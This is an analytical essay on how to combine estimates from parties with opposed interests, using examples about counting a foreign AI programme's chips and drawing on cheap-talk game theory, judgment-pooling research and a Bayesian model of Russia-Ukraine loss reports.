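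The two parties in this example have directly opposed motives, and each leans in the predicted direction by the same amount. Even so, coverage is lower than for two honest parties with unrelated errors. The width of the range is always 2*b*, so it depends only on how far the parties lean and does not show how wrong the source might be. If both parties adjusted the figure by only half as much, the range would look twice as precise, but its coverage would fall to 20 per cent.

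For the earlier reports of 200 and 800 units, these calculations give very different chances that the range contains the true value. If the two parties lean by 300 in opposite directions and their separate errors have a standard deviation of 100, the range almost certainly contains it. If neither party leans and their separate errors have a standard deviation of 600, the chance is 52 per cent. If both parties started from the same figure, whose error has a standard deviation of 600, and one subtracted 300 while the other added 300, the chance is 38 per cent.

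Parties usually come to share an error through circular reporting, in which one piece of information arrives by several routes and looks like several pieces. Suppose a consultancy guesses a factory's output. A newspaper prints the guess, a ministry cites the newspaper, and a trade association disputes the ministry's figure and gives one a quarter lower. The consultancy then sees that both the ministry and the trade association have published numbers close to its own, and becomes more confident. Something similar happened with the forged documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. An American intelligence official later recalled that the story had seemed to come from lots of places.

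Estimates of foreign programmes are especially likely to share a source, because a first-hand count is expensive and often impossible, while anyone can adjust an existing figure. This happens even when the parties oppose each other. A critic has to quote the number he is attacking, and often finds it easier to argue that it is a third too high than to make a new count. An analyst can detect a shared source only by tracing each estimate back to whoever first counted something. If two supposedly separate estimates leave out the same factory, they probably have the same origin.

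### Different quantities, hidden capacity and old figures

Opposed motives also don't help when the parties measure different things. Suppose the target programme makes 500 AI chips, each containing two dies, for a total of 1,000 dies. Party A, which wants the number to look low, counts dies and reports 800, a fifth too few. Party B, which wants the number to look high, counts chips and reports 600, a fifth too many. Both parties have erred in the direction the analyst predicted, but if the analyst reads both figures as "units", the range is 600 to 800 and contains neither 500 nor 1,000. Halving A's figure to convert it to chips gives a range of 400 to 600, which contains the true figure of 500.

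In this example, the analyst can tell something is wrong because the party that should be low has published the higher figure. If A had counted chips and B had counted dies, with the same errors of a fifth, they would have reported 400 and 1,200. The range would have contained the true value in either unit, and the analyst would have had no reason to notice that it was four times as wide as necessary.

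The second problem is capacity that no party can see, like the large plant missing from both parties' lists of factories in the invented case. Even an exaggerated estimate can then be too low. Hidden capacity always moves the true value towards the top of the range or beyond it, so an analyst who suspects it should trust the upper end less but doesn't need to change the lower end. The opposite happens when everyone counts something that doesn't exist, such as a data centre that a company announced but never built.

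Manski's method for handling missing information doesn't depend on motives. Suppose outsiders know of 100 data centres and want the share that run on Chinese-made chips. They can determine this for 70 of them, of which 28 do. If none of the other 30 does, the share is 28 per cent, and if all of them do, it is 58 per cent. The bound is 30 percentage points wide because 30 per cent of the sites are unobserved. Many researchers would instead assume that the missing sites resemble the others and report 40 per cent. Manski thinks that assumption is rarely credible for observational data, and it is even less credible when a government chooses what to hide. However, his bound depends on knowing that there are 100 data centres. If nobody knows how many there are, the observed sites put no upper limit on the total, and an opposed party that can't see the rest can't provide one.

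A range can also contain the true value when the parties make their estimates but miss it by the time someone uses the range. Suppose the estimates are 200 and 800, and the true value starts at 500 and doubles every year. After *t* years it is 500 × 2*ᵗ*, which passes 800 when 2*ᵗ* = 1.6. That gives *t* = log₂ 1.6 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. If the parties' data were already six months old at publication, readers have about two months before the true value rises above the range.

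The two estimates may differ only because they were made at different times. Going from 200 to 800 takes two doublings, so if the true value doubles every year, two accurate counts made two years apart would produce the same range. In that case, an analyst would be wrong to attribute the gap to the parties' conflicting interests.

The analyst can try to correct out-of-date estimates by projecting both forward to the present. But that requires assuming a growth rate, which makes the result less credible, and applying the same wrong rate to both estimates gives them a shared error. An estimate of the rival's lag goes out of date more slowly than a chip count because it compares two advancing programmes, but the lag still changes, as Epoch AI's figures since 2023 show.

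### "Bracketing" in the averaging of judgements

Psychologists use "bracketing" in a related but different sense. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006), two judges bracket the truth when their estimates fall on opposite sides of it. The error of the averaged estimate must then be smaller than the average of the two judges' errors.

Suppose two judges estimate 200 and 800 and the truth is 230. They are wrong by 30 and 570, or 300 on average, while the average of their estimates, 500, is wrong by 270. The averaged estimate is slightly better than the average judge but far worse than the better one. If the truth is 900, outside their range, the judges are wrong by 700 and 100, or 400 on average. The averaged estimate is also wrong by 400, so it does no better or worse than the average judge. Larrick and Soll found in their experiments that people commonly expected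 averaging to do no better than the average judge even when the judges bracketed the truth. This mistake became less common when bracketing was frequent or easy to see.

For Larrick and Soll, estimates either bracket the true value or they don't, and researchers who know the right answers can count how often they do. An analyst of a foreign AI programme doesn't know the right answer and is assuming that the estimates bracket it. Larrick and Soll's result is also about the size of the average error, and sets no limits on the true value. Manski adds a caution from climate modelling, where scientists had noticed that the average of several models tends to be more accurate than the individual models are on average. He points out that this advantage can follow from the algebra of how one measures error, so it isn't evidence that the models are any good.

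The range between two guesses can miss the true value more often than it contains it, even when the second guess is made from a very different point of view. In *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025) asked nearly 2,400 British and American adults questions such as what percentage of the world's tea China produces. Each person answered every question twice. When people were just asked to guess again, their two guesses bracketed the truth 21 per cent of the time in one experiment and 18 per cent in another. When they had to answer the second time as a friend with very different views would, the rates rose to 36 and 42 per cent.

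These figures are about what shared error would predict. If two unbiased normal errors have a correlation of *r*, coverage is arccos(*r*)/π, which is 50 per cent at a correlation of zero and 33 per cent at 0.5. People's first and second guesses had a correlation of about 0.75, for which the formula gives 23 per cent. For guesses made as a disagreeing friend, the correlation was 0.33 and the formula gives 39 per cent. The match may be partly luck, because Van de Calseyde and Efendić correlated the guesses, not their errors. The participants also had no stake in the answers, so their rates can't be carried over to governments and chip companies, whose opposed biases may be much stronger.

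Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* reports Soll's view that bracketing is possible only when people have different perspectives, information and training. This is a bit too strong, since two similar people can bracket the truth by luck. A Chinese laboratory and an American ministry have different perspectives, but not different information if both have read the same table of benchmark scores.

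### The price of higher coverage

Strong opposed biases make a range more likely to contain the true value but less useful. When two parties are biased by 2*s* in opposite directions, coverage rises from 50 to 96 per cent, but the range is on average about three and a half times as wide as it would be if neither were biased. At 3*s* each way, coverage is 99.7 per cent and the range is 1.5 times as wide as at 2*s*. The same trade-off appears in the Missouri study, where the bounds widen as the outside event affects the groups more differently. In the extreme case, one party could report zero chips and the other a billion, and the range would contain any country's true output but be uninformative.

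Coverage, meaning how often ranges contain the true value, is a bad way to judge them on its own. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* compares several methods of merging different people's ranges, and scores them on squared error as well as coverage. One method, enveloping, keeps the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit, much as bracketing does. A different method, based on quartiles, best combined accuracy with informativeness.

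Opposed biases also produce a wider range than unbiased estimates need for the same coverage. If two unbiased parties published the standard deviation of their errors along with their estimates, an analyst could average the estimates and add a margin on each side. A range 2.8*s* wide would then give 96 per cent coverage, compared with 4.0*s* when the parties lean by 2*s* in opposite directions.

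## Do opposed parties reveal the truth if each expects to be discounted?

A party can change what it publishes once it knows how readers will correct for its bias, so that bias isn't fixed like the error of a scale that always reads two kilos heavy. Suppose the true value is 500 units, party B wants readers to believe 600, and readers halve whatever B publishes. B publishes 1,200, so readers believe 600. If they start dividing by four, B publishes 2,400.

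No other divisor works either. If B always wants readers to believe 1.2 times the truth and they divide its estimate by *d*, B publishes 1.2*d* times the truth. To get the truth, readers would have to divide by 1.2*d*, and B would then raise its estimate again.

Halving does more damage when B doesn't know about the rule. B publishes 600, and readers halve it to 300. If party A has published 400, the corrected range is 300 to 400, which excludes the true value, although the uncorrected range of 400 to 600 included it. An analyst who only wants bounds is therefore safer using the raw figures. A high-leaning party that expects a discount will exaggerate more, but this widens the raw range without excluding the true value.

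### How much an interested party can credibly say

Economists use the term cheap talk for claims that are free to make and that nobody can verify. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender who knows the truth makes a claim to a reader, who then acts on it. The reader knows which way the sender leans and by how much. Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In every one, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth.

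Wolitzky (2024) works through the simplest version in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course. The truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the reader to believe the truth plus a bias *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the reader's estimate and the estimate that side wants. If *b* = 1/20 and the scale represents 0 to 1,500 chips, the sender wants the reader to overestimate by 75 chips.

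Exact honesty can't last, because if the reader believed every figure, the sender would add 75 to it. Broad categories can last. A sender that has to choose between "low" and "middle" can't add just 75, and jumping to the higher category may overshoot by more than honesty would undershoot. If the truth is exactly on the boundary between two categories, the sender must be indifferent between them. The figure it would like, the boundary plus *b*, is then halfway between the midpoints of the two intervals. If θ*ₙ* is the *n*th boundary, this condition simplifies to

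θ*ₙ*₊₁ − θ*ₙ* = (θ*ₙ* − θ*ₙ*₋₁) + 4*b*

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which here is a fifth of the scale. With three intervals, the lowest of length *x*,

*x* + (*x* + 1/5) + (*x* + 2/5) = 1

which gives *x* = 2/15 and puts the boundaries at 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals would need 4*x* + 6/5 = 1, which makes *x* negative, so three is the most the sender can convey.

| Claim | Interval | In chips | Reader's estimate |
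|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 2/15 | 0 to 200 | 100 |
| Middle | 2/15 to 7/15 | 200 to 700 | 450 |
| High | 7/15 to 1 | 700 to 1,500 | 1,100 |

For example, a sender that knows of 150 chips would like the reader to believe there are 225. The reader will estimate 100 if the sender says "low" and 450 if it says "middle". The sender honestly says "low" because 100 is closer to 225.

Real parties publish figures, but if a party with this bias claimed 812 chips, the reader could conclude no more than "over 700". The intervals are much narrower at the low end, so a party that wants to look strong can be fairly precise about weakness but has to be vague when it claims strength. This is a reason to give extra weight to statements against interest.

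The loss of information is large compared with the bias that causes it. The sender wants to mislead by only 75 chips, but the reader's typical (root-mean-square) error is 189 chips with the three categories, compared with 433 with no communication. The sender's own loss includes the reader's error, so it would be better off if it could commit to telling the truth, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so.

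If the bias reaches a quarter of the scale, or 375 chips, no claim conveys any information. Even when the bias is small, the sender may convey fewer than the maximum of three categories, because there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the reader ignores every claim and the sender therefore has no reason to make its claims informative. When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium leaves them no better off than babbling. A reader can't do better by believing the opposite of what a thoroughly hostile government says, because a government that expected this would adjust its claims.

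### How one party can check another

A second party that also knows the truth might keep the first one honest. Wolitzky describes a crude way to arrange this, which he calls "shooting the senders". The reader asks both parties and, if their answers differ, does something both dislike. Neither party can then gain by lying while the other tells the truth. But the reader must be willing to carry out the threat, and a single honest mistake would trigger the punishment.

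In Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001), a decision maker consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second is always beneficial if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

An example on the 1,500-chip scale shows why opposite biases help. Party B, which wants the reader to believe 75 more than the truth, speaks first, and Party A, which wants the reader to believe 75 less, can then agree or object. Suppose B says 600. If that is true, A wants the reader to believe 525 and gains from any belief between 450 and 600. The reader should therefore ignore an objection that names a figure in that range, since A would make it even if 600 were true. An objection that names 450 or less is believable because A would gain nothing from it if 600 were true.

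Now suppose the truth is 560 and B says 600. A wants the reader to believe 485. If A agrees, the reader believes 600, which is 115 too high for A. If A objects with 450, the reader believes 450, which is only 35 too low, so A objects. B wants the reader to believe 635, so 450 is a worse result for B than the 560 it would have got by telling the truth. B foresees this and says 560.

The check fails near the bottom of the scale. If the truth is 40 and B says 115, a believable objection would have to be minus 35 or lower, but a chip count can't be negative. The reader can therefore learn the true value exactly if it is above 150, but otherwise learns only that it is below 150. This agrees with Krishna and Morgan's general result that a reader who consults two experts in sequence can't always learn the exact truth. They found that a longer debate, with a chance of rebuttal, may allow the reader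 to learn it.

In this example, B tells the truth because A could object, so A never has to. Above 150, the two parties therefore support the same number despite their opposite interests, and there is no range between them. But DeepSeek's and CAISI's claims differed by about eight months. That gap suggests that at least one of the model's conditions doesn't hold, for instance because the parties don't know the truth or are measuring different things.

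Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that opposed experts can reveal more when the reader wants to know several quantities at once. With more than one expert, the reader can then generally learn the whole truth, however large the conflict of interest, by asking each expert about something it has no reason to distort.

Suppose a country's models and chips are each scored out of 100 for strength. A foreign chip seller wants the models to look stronger and the chips to look weaker, by the same amount. An agency seeking funding wants both to look stronger than they are, again by the same amount. The seller has no reason to misreport the sum of the scores, because raising it would make the chips look better as well as the models. The agency has no reason to misreport the difference between them. If the seller says the sum is 130 and the agency says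 the models are 30 points ahead, the scores must be 80 for the models and 50 for the chips.

Opposed parties can reveal the whole truth only if their biases don't lie along the same line. Parties with exactly opposite aims, the kind an analyst who wants a bracket would look for, fail that condition. If one party wants both scores to look higher and the other wants both to look lower, they will both report the difference between the scores honestly, but neither can be trusted on the sum.

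The scores must also be able to vary independently. According to Wolitzky, Ambrus and Takahashi showed that full revelation can fail when the possible values are limited. Suppose everyone knows how many chips a country has, but not how many train new models and how many serve users. A party that wants the training share to look large has a reason to understate the number serving users, because that leaves more chips for training. In all these theoretical models, the reader also has to know each party's bias, but for many real parties even the direction of that bias is undetermined.

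### Evidence that a party can withhold but not forge

The problem changes when a party can show evidence the reader can check. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a party can withhold information but can't lie. A made-up table of test scores is cheap talk, but if a party publishes a model's weights, readers can verify at least what that model can do.

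Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker can depend on people with a stake in the decision. If those people's interests are opposed enough, competition between them can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need to know much beforehand or to see through anyone's strategy.

Suppose a reader starts with an estimate of 500 chips and six genuine documents exist. Three, including a report of a factory fault, should lower the estimate by 100, 70 and 50. The other three, including a contract for more electricity, should raise it by 120, 90 and 40. Party A publishes everything that lowers the figure and party B everything that raises it. A reader who saw only A's documents would estimate 280, and one who saw only B's would estimate 750. A reader who sees both sets arrives at 530, the same answer as someone with access to every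 file, without having to work out anybody's motive or discount anything.

This works because each party holds the documents that help it. If only A has the document worth +90, which hurts A's case, A withholds it and the reader arrives at 440. The reader then also needs to be sceptical and ask why nobody has produced a document that ought to exist. Milgrom and Roberts found that in some settings competition and sophisticated scepticism are enough only in combination.

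How much to infer from silence depends on what else could explain it. DeepSeek's report does not name the chips used for V4. This is fairly weak evidence that they were smuggled, because a company may also keep its suppliers secret for commercial reasons. A strict sceptic would conclude that they were smuggled, on the assumption that a company with nothing to hide would have named them. That inference would be stronger if every laboratory with legal chips routinely named them.

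Secret programmes are a hard case for this approach. The most informative documents belong to the programme itself, and an intelligence agency that has some of them may be unable to publish them without revealing how it got them. If the agency publishes only its conclusion, readers cannot verify it, however good the evidence.

Many claims fall between the two extremes, because lying is possible but risky. An army that has killed civilians in an air strike, for example, would like to report no deaths, while its opponents would like to report many. If investigators are likely to reach the site, the army may admit to a figure near the truth, because it would lose more support by being caught in a denial than by admitting the deaths. If nobody can get there, it can deny everything. A rise in admitted deaths might therefore mean only that more investigators are getting through. Statements about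 chips have the same problem. Huang flatly claimed "no diversion", but stated this only as a belief once he was under oath.

### When opposite slants cancel

Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2021), in *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information*, model two news sources that slant their reports in opposite directions by an amount the reader doesn't know. The reader wants to learn a quantity ω, such as the cost of a policy. One political party benefits if the public believes that ω is high, and the size of this benefit, *v*, is known to the sources but not to the reader. On average, the two sources report

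source 1: ω + φ₁*v*

source 2: ω − φ₂*v*

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the strengths of their slants. Each report also contains noise. If the reader gives source 1 a weight of φ₂/(φ₁ + φ₂) and source 2 a weight of φ₁/(φ₁ + φ₂), the terms in *v* cancel and ω is left. The less slanted source gets the greater weight.

For example, suppose ω is 500, *v* is 100, and source 1 slants twice as strongly as source 2. Ignoring noise, they report 700 and 400. A third of 700 plus two-thirds of 400 is 500, whereas the midpoint is 550. The same weights would work if *v* were 10, 1,000, or negative (meaning the sources had swapped directions), so the reader needs to know only the ratio of the two slants.

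The slants cancel only if both depend on the same *v*, and a chip company and a ministry probably respond to different pressures. If *v* is 100 for source 1 but 40 for source 2, the reports are 700 and 460 and the weighted average is 540. Shared error doesn't cancel at all, because the weights add up to one. If both sources miss the same 200 chips, the average will be 200 too low.

The sources in this model choose how strongly to slant their reports and how noisy to make them, knowing that the reader will divide attention between them accordingly. They earn money from attention and face some pressure to slant. Liang and colleagues found that stronger incentives to slant also make the reporting noisier. A precise source attracts readers early on, but in the long run a reader comparing two slanted sources spends more time on the noisier one, because it takes longer to learn what it is saying.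 Strong slants make each source more necessary as a check on the other, so the sources compete less for early readers and have less reason to be precise.

In equilibrium both sources choose the same slant φ and the same noise

ζ = φσ/√*r*

where σ is the reader's uncertainty about *v* and *r* measures how impatient the sources are. If φ doubles, the noise doubles, and the reader needs four times as much reading to learn the same amount. Two strongly slanted sources can therefore have biases that cancel perfectly and still be a slow way to find out the truth. This part of the model fits news outlets better than governments, which don't usually publish estimates to sell advertising.

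### Parties that do not know the truth

Crawford and Sobel, Krishna and Morgan, and Battaglini all assume that the senders know the truth. Foreign estimators of a secret AI programme don't know the truth, and each one's information contains some noise of its own.

Crawford and Sobel's main result still holds if the sender can only estimate the truth. With squared losses, the sender's best estimate takes the place of the truth, so the reader learns which interval contains that estimate. The interval boundaries may move, and the sender's error adds to the reader's. If the sender's best estimates were spread evenly over the 1,500-chip scale and typically wrong by 150 chips, the reader's typical error would rise from 189 chips to about 241.

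Blume, Board and Kawamura found in *Noisy Talk* that communication from a single sender improves, at almost every level of bias, when a small share of messages go wrong on the way to the reader. These errors weaken the sender's temptation to shade its claims. The sender in their model still knows the truth, however, so the result is of little help to a reader whose sources are guessing.

Arrangements that depend on catching a liar do much worse. In the debate over 600 chips, A objected whenever it knew of a lower figure than B's. If both parties have only noisy estimates, A's will be lower than B's about half the time even when B is honest, and every believable objection lowers the reader's estimate by at least 150. A reader who punished all disagreement would punish honest parties most of the time.

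Battaglini tested a milder form of this problem, in which each sender has a very small chance of having seen a random value instead of the truth. According to Wolitzky, full revelation of a single quantity fails that test if the biases are large enough. With two or more quantities it generally passes, because no combination of reports proves that somebody lied. The seller's 130 and the agency's 30 would be treated as two slightly wrong numbers. But the test assumes that mistakes are very rare, while an outsider estimating China's chips is ordinarily almost certain to be wrong by some amount.

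Krishna and Morgan's advice against consulting a second expert with the same bias doesn't apply in this case either, because their second expert knows nothing that the first doesn't. Whether sources have different information matters more here than whether their interests are opposed. Two chip companies that both want a high estimate may have visited different factories, so a reader who allows for their bias can learn something from each.

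Disclosure is more robust because nobody needs to know the total. In the example of the six documents, neither A nor B had to know how many chips there were, only which of their own documents supported a higher or lower count. The model in Liang and colleagues includes noise, which averages out if the reader can keep consulting the same two sources about the same quantity. But an analyst of a foreign AI programme usually gets one figure from each source, and the true value changes within a few months.

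### A programme with several audiences

The target programme knows a good deal about its own capability, so models with an informed sender fit it better than they fit outsiders. But it usually has more than one audience. A Chinese laboratory may want investors to overestimate it and Washington to underestimate it.

Conflicting pressures can make the laboratory's public statements more reliable than its private ones. In *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2008) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to two readers and found that a sender who can't credibly tell either reader anything in private may still be able to inform both in public. Suppose the laboratory wants investors to overestimate it by 75 chips and Washington to underestimate it by 75. In private, it can credibly convey only three categories to each. In public, it has to give both the same figure, and if it cares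 about them equally, the two pressures cancel and it does best by telling the truth. If investors matter twice as much as Washington, it still wants the public estimate to be too high, but only by 25 chips, and it can convey five categories, with boundaries at 100, 300, 600 and 1,000 chips.

Tang Jie's remark that the gap might be widening could be an example. If the opposite pressures on him were about equal, his remark deserves more trust than one from somebody with a single clear motive.

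A public statement can also be less informative than a private one. A laboratory whose interests agree with its own government's but conflict sharply with Washington's could tell its government the truth in private. In public, it may be so tempted to mislead Washington that neither audience can learn anything from what it says. Foreign analysts usually see only the public statements.

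## How can opposed estimates be combined?

People who have to plan around a rival's capability often want a single number, so someone has to combine the conflicting estimates. Suppose a rival government estimates that the target programme has 200,000 AI chips and a chip seller estimates 800,000. The arithmetic mean is 500,000, and the geometric mean is 400,000, which is double the low estimate and half the high one.

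A research institute then publishes a third estimate of 300,000. The analyst can now also use the median, which is the middle estimate, or a trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest estimates and averages the rest. With three estimates, trimming leaves only the middle one, so both rules give 300,000. The table also shows what happens if the chip seller doubles its estimate to 1.6 million.

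| Rule | Two estimates | Two, high one doubled | Three estimates | Three, high one doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range | 200,000–800,000 | 200,000–1,600,000 | 200,000–800,000 | 200,000–1,600,000 |
| Arithmetic mean | 500,000 | 900,000 | 433,000 | 700,000 |
| Geometric mean | 400,000 | 566,000 | 363,000 | 458,000 |
| Median | 500,000 | 900,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Trimmed mean | – | – | 300,000 | 300,000 |

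### How a party can move the result

A seller that knows the analyst will take the midpoint can choose the result. If the other party's estimate is 200,000, the seller can double its own from 800,000 to 1.6 million and raise the midpoint to 900,000, which is more than it first claimed. To get a midpoint of 600,000, it needs to publish 1 million. If the analyst uses the geometric mean, the seller has to publish 1.8 million to get the same result, and readers are more likely to find that figure absurd.

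The geometric mean protects less than the midpoint does against a party that understates. If the rival government cuts its estimate from 200,000 to 50,000, the midpoint falls from 500,000 to 425,000, but the geometric mean falls from 400,000 to 200,000. An estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other estimates.

With three estimates, the seller can't raise the median by exaggerating, because any figure above 300,000 leaves the institute's estimate in the middle. But the institute can set the median anywhere between 200,000 and 800,000 by changing its estimate, so it matters a great deal whether the institute has a stake in the result. The seller can also find allies, and if two trade groups publish 850,000 and 900,000, the median of the five estimates is 800,000 and the trimmed mean is 650,000.

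### When each rule is defensible

Reporting the full range makes sense if there is good evidence that one estimate is too high and the other too low, and if a wide range is precise enough for the decision. The arithmetic mean suits errors that add or subtract similar numbers of chips, as might happen when two teams inspect the same data centres and each misses some machines and counts others twice.

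The geometric mean suits errors that multiply. Someone estimating chip output might multiply the number of wafers by the chips on each wafer and by the share of chips that work. A mistake in any of these scales the total, so an estimate of half the true figure may be about as likely as one of double it.

The median and the trimmed mean are useful when several estimates are independent and fewer than half of the parties distort theirs badly. They don't help if most parties are biased in the same direction. If the truth is 300,000 and three parties report 600,000, 700,000 and 800,000, the median is 700,000.

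The midpoint between two estimates depends on which quantity the analyst averages, but the true value doesn't, so "the truth is in the middle" isn't a reason to use any of these rules. Suppose training a certain model takes 1.6 million chip-months, and the two estimates of the programme's supply are 200,000 and 800,000 chips. Training would take eight months with the lower number and two with the higher. The midpoint in chips is 500,000, but the midpoint in months is five, which corresponds to 320,000 chips.

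### Pooling estimates that come with intervals

Some parties publish an interval as well as a best estimate, so the analyst can combine whole probability distributions. This doesn't work for low and high estimates with no probability attached. For example, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records deaths in wars, gives low and high estimates that are not confidence bounds, according to *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024).

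To get a real distribution, Vesco and colleagues asked the programme's coders how many people had probably died, given the number on record. The coders believed the programme generally recorded too few deaths. They estimated that the true number was around 100 per cent higher than the recorded number for events with one recorded death, and around 30 per cent higher for events with 100.

Suppose party A gives a 95 per cent interval of 300,000 to 500,000 chips and party B gives one of 300,000 to 900,000. Both estimates are bell curves, centred on 400,000 and 600,000 respectively. There are three common ways to pool them.

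| Method, with equal weights | How it works | Pooled 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | Average the probabilities that A and B give to each possible number | 300,000–852,000 |
| Averaging quantiles | Average A's and B's lower limits, then their medians, then their upper limits, and so on | 300,000–700,000 |
| Logarithmic pooling | Take the geometric mean of the two probability curves and rescale it so that the probabilities add up to one | 286,000–554,000 |

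Linear pooling keeps any value that at least one party considers plausible. Logarithmic pooling gives more weight to values that both consider plausible, and to the party that claims to be more certain. Here the logarithmic pool is centred on 420,000, close to A's estimate.

An interested party can distort the combined estimate by claiming precision it doesn't have. If A narrowed its interval to 390,000–410,000, the logarithmic pool would centre almost exactly on 400,000, and B's estimate would hardly affect the result. In a linear pool, A's estimate would still supply only half the probability. Averaging quantiles would keep the centre at 500,000 but narrow the interval to 345,000–655,000, so A's false confidence would make the result look more precise than it is.

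### What pooling does to calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 95 per cent of their 95 per cent intervals contain the true value. Pooling calibrated forecasts can still produce a forecast that isn't calibrated.

Suppose a country has two chip factories. Each is expected to make 250,000 chips, with a standard deviation of 100,000, and their outputs are unrelated. An honest inspector visits the first factory, finds 350,000 chips and estimates a total of 600,000. Another visits the second, finds 300,000 and estimates 550,000. Each inspector's 95 per cent interval extends 196,000 either side of the estimate and is perfectly calibrated.

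If an analyst averages the inspectors' quantiles, the pooled interval is as wide as each inspector's, but its centre is usually closer to the truth because it uses information from both factories. The supposed 95 per cent interval would therefore contain the truth 99.4 per cent of the time. Linear pooling would make the interval wider still. In general, a linear pool of differing calibrated forecasts is too spread out.

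The true total in this example is 650,000, which is higher than either inspector's estimate. An analyst who knew that the inspectors had visited different factories would add the two counts. None of the pooling rules can do that, because they use only the estimates and not information about what each inspector saw.

In practice people usually give intervals that are too narrow, so the extra width can help. If both inspectors halved the width of their intervals, each would contain the truth only 67 per cent of the time, while the averaged interval would contain it 83 per cent of the time. But if both had visited the same factory, they would have given the same interval, and averaging would have changed nothing.

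The best rule for combining estimates depends on how overconfident the parties are and how much information they share. The quartile rule that did best in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* may not do best with estimates from governments or chip companies, which may set the limits of their ranges to influence their audience.

### A model that estimates each party's bias

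Another approach is to estimate the parties' biases and the truth together. Radford, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, did this for losses in the first year of the full-scale war between Russia and Ukraine. On 21 September 2022 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that 5,937 Russian soldiers had died, while the Ukrainian defence ministry put the number at 55,510 that same week.

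Radford and colleagues collected 4,609 reports of losses from governments, news outlets and social media. They sorted the reports into seven groups by who made the claim, regardless of who published it. Ukrainian sources supplied 3,858 of the reports, Russian sources 247, open-source investigators 169, the United Nations 78, American sources 71, British sources 32 and all others 154. The reports covered 21 categories of loss, including tanks, helicopters and military deaths, and 96.5 per cent of them gave running totals since the start of the war instead of losses for one day.

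For running totals, the main equation is in essence

ln(expected report) = ln(true total to date) + bias + adjustment for "at least" or "at most"

Because the equation uses logarithms, the bias works as a multiplier on the truth. If a source's multiplier is 0.3 and 10,000 soldiers have died, its expected report is 3,000. Each group of sources has a separate bias for each country's losses and each category, so the Russian bias on Russian deaths can differ from the Russian bias on Ukrainian tanks. The last term accounts for claims such as "at least 50". Noise makes actual reports scatter around the expected value.

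In the model, the true total is the sum of daily losses, which follow a flexible curve over the year. The model also allows different kinds of loss to rise and fall together, so if a month has few reports of deaths but many of destroyed vehicles, the vehicle reports help to estimate the deaths.

When a source has little data on a category, the model estimates its bias there partly from its bias on other categories. The model is Bayesian, so Radford and colleagues had to specify prior distributions, which describe what they considered plausible before looking at the data. Their priors centre every bias on zero, meaning a multiplier of one. Radford, Dai and colleagues explain in *Estimating troop losses on both sides in the Russia-Ukraine war* that they began by assuming that no source was biased, then used the data to identify which ones consistently reported above or below others.

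The model put Russian military deaths at 31,532 by 21 September 2022, between the two official claims. For the whole first year it gave 76,687, with a 95 per cent interval of 38,670 to 139,772, and 17,223 Ukrainian deaths, with an interval of 6,219 to 39,105. The estimated multipliers for military deaths were:

| | Russian deaths | Ukrainian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Russian sources | 0.3 (0.1–0.5) | 4.3 |
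| Ukrainian sources | Nearly 2 (1.0–3.4) | No evidence of bias |

The 0.3 means that Russian sources reported about three of every ten Russian deaths, so the model implies that Russia under-reported its deaths by about 70 per cent. Vesco and colleagues misread the figure when summarising the study and wrote that Russia under-reported its deaths by 30 per cent.

The midpoint of the two official claims for September is 30,724, so here a much simpler rule gives nearly the same answer as the model. The geometric mean is only about 18,200. Unlike the midpoint, the model also provides a daily series, an interval and estimates for tanks and aircraft, but these don't make its figure for deaths more accurate.

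### What determines the model's answer?

In the equation, the truth and the bias appear only as a sum. If the true total were twice as high and every source's multiplier half as large, the expected reports would be the same. The reports can therefore show how far apart the sources are, but where the truth lies relative to all of them has to be determined from the priors.

Suppose, in a simplified version of the model, that each party's multiplier is equally likely to be too high or too low, by similar factors, and that the noise is negligible. If the two chip estimates are 200,000 and 800,000, the most probable true number is their geometric mean, 400,000, which implies multipliers of 0.5 and 2. The same estimates give 283,000 if the analyst expects the seller to double the true number and the rival government to be honest, and 800,000 if the analyst expects both parties to miss half the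 chips.

More reports from the same two parties wouldn't help much. Suppose the multipliers are typically wrong by a factor of two. Even if one party published a thousand estimates averaging 200,000 and the other a thousand averaging 800,000, the 95 per cent interval for the truth would still run from about 153,000 to just over 1 million. Repetition reduces the noise but would show only that the parties consistently disagree. Reports from additional parties would narrow the interval if their biases were unrelated.

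A party can still gain weight in the estimate by publishing more reports. In the simplified model, suppose noise and bias typically contribute equally to the error in a single report. If the rival government publishes once and the seller publishes constantly, the estimate rises from 400,000 towards 504,000. It can't go higher, because the model attributes the seller's consistency partly to a consistent bias.

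For the same reason, the Ukrainian reports don't outweigh the Russian ones just because there are nearly 16 times as many. They do provide most of the information about how losses changed over time. But the 3,858 Ukrainian reports overlap. A running total published on Tuesday includes everything in Monday's, so an early mistake carries over into all the later reports. After allowing for the source's bias, the equation treats the reports' errors as unrelated, which probably makes the data look more informative than they are.

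The other sources could have balanced the official claims, but several had the same sympathies or the same limited access. The United States and Britain were supporting Ukraine, and none of the outside groups could count the Russian dead directly. If most of the groups overestimate Russian deaths, a model whose priors for each group's bias are centred on zero will overestimate them too.

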